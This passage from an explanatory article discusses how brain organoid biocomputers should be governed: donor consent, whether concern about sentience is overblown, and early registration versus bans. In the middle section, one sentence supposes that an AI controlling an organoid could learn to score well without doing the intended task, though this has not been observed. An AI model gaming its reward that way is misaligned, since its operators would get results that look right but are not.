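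Going back to earlier donors is harder. Biobanks don't routinely keep information linking a cell line to its donor, tracing people is expensive, and some donors don't want to be contacted. Donors may also be unable to withdraw in practice once laboratories have made and distributed a line. One inadequate consent form could affect a company's whole stock of neurons if they all came from the same donor. The simplest remedy is to start a new line from someone who has explicitly agreed to their cells being used for computing, which would be cheaper while a company still has few machines.

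### Whether sentience is a distraction

Harris and colleagues think consciousness gets far too much attention in debates about organoids and AI. They sort the risks by the evidence for them. Contaminated cell lines, differences between batches, biased data, disputes over who owns data, and cyberattacks have already occurred in related fields. They think an AI controlling an organoid in a closed loop could plausibly learn to score well without doing the intended task, though this has not yet been observed. They put artificial consciousness in their weakest category, which is for possibilities with no evidence for or against them.

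They give several reasons why the weakest category attracts so much interest. A suffering brain in a dish is easy to imagine and makes a better story than data governance. Universities and companies benefit from dramatic publicity. People also bring worries about advanced AI into discussions of organoids. They argue that this interest could lead to unnecessary regulation that delays useful medicine and takes resources away from animals that almost certainly can suffer.

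Hartung is similarly unworried about current tissue. He told Spichak that the field is "so far away" from producing anything relevant for ethicists. But he has an ethicist at every laboratory meeting, so he evidently doesn't think ethical advice can wait.

Harris and colleagues also compare organoids with living brain tissue that surgeons remove from patients and researchers have long kept alive for experiments. This tissue is mature, can be larger than an organoid, and may have helped store memories, yet people generally treat it as unconscious and without moral status. Anyone who wants to protect a flat culture should explain why they wouldn't also protect a slice of adult cortex. But the comparison helps only if people are right about removed tissue. It is also of little use for judging future biocomputers, because engineers are trying to build larger, better-connected and more capable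 systems from organoids, not from slices of cortex.

The objection is strongest against exaggerated claims. Researchers who use organoids to study disease fear that talk of thinking or feeling tissue will provoke a public backlash and lead lawmakers to pass rules that also hinder medical work. Claims about either intelligence or suffering can have this effect. A company that advertises its cells as intelligent has little reason to object when people ask whether those cells can suffer.

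Many early measures would help with both the immediate and the speculative problems. A register of projects would show whether anyone was building pain circuits and help researchers track contaminated cells. Giving donors a clear consent form would respect them whether or not the tissue could ever feel. Harris and colleagues accept some speculative work if it identifies warning signs and stays tied to the evidence. They mainly object to letting such work dominate and to legislating for abilities that tissue may never have.

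Those who want rules early can also argue that they are easier to introduce then. Cortical Labs has so few paying customers that asking each one to describe an experiment would take little work. Asking would be much harder after thousands of businesses had built products that relied on unrestricted access. Participants at Asilomar likewise thought it more prudent to set up monitoring while the risks were theoretical than to rush to do so once the tissue had acquired troubling abilities.

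This argument supports some rules much better than others. A logging requirement is a small burden even if no culture ever becomes conscious, and an institution can easily drop it. A ban on complex organoids could deprive patients of a treatment, and the Nuffield Council warns that regulating too early can impose limits out of proportion to the danger. It also warns that waiting too long could lead to a hurried law after a scandal. Registration, specific consent and a question about each customer's purpose could begin now, before anyone settles what makes tissue conscious.
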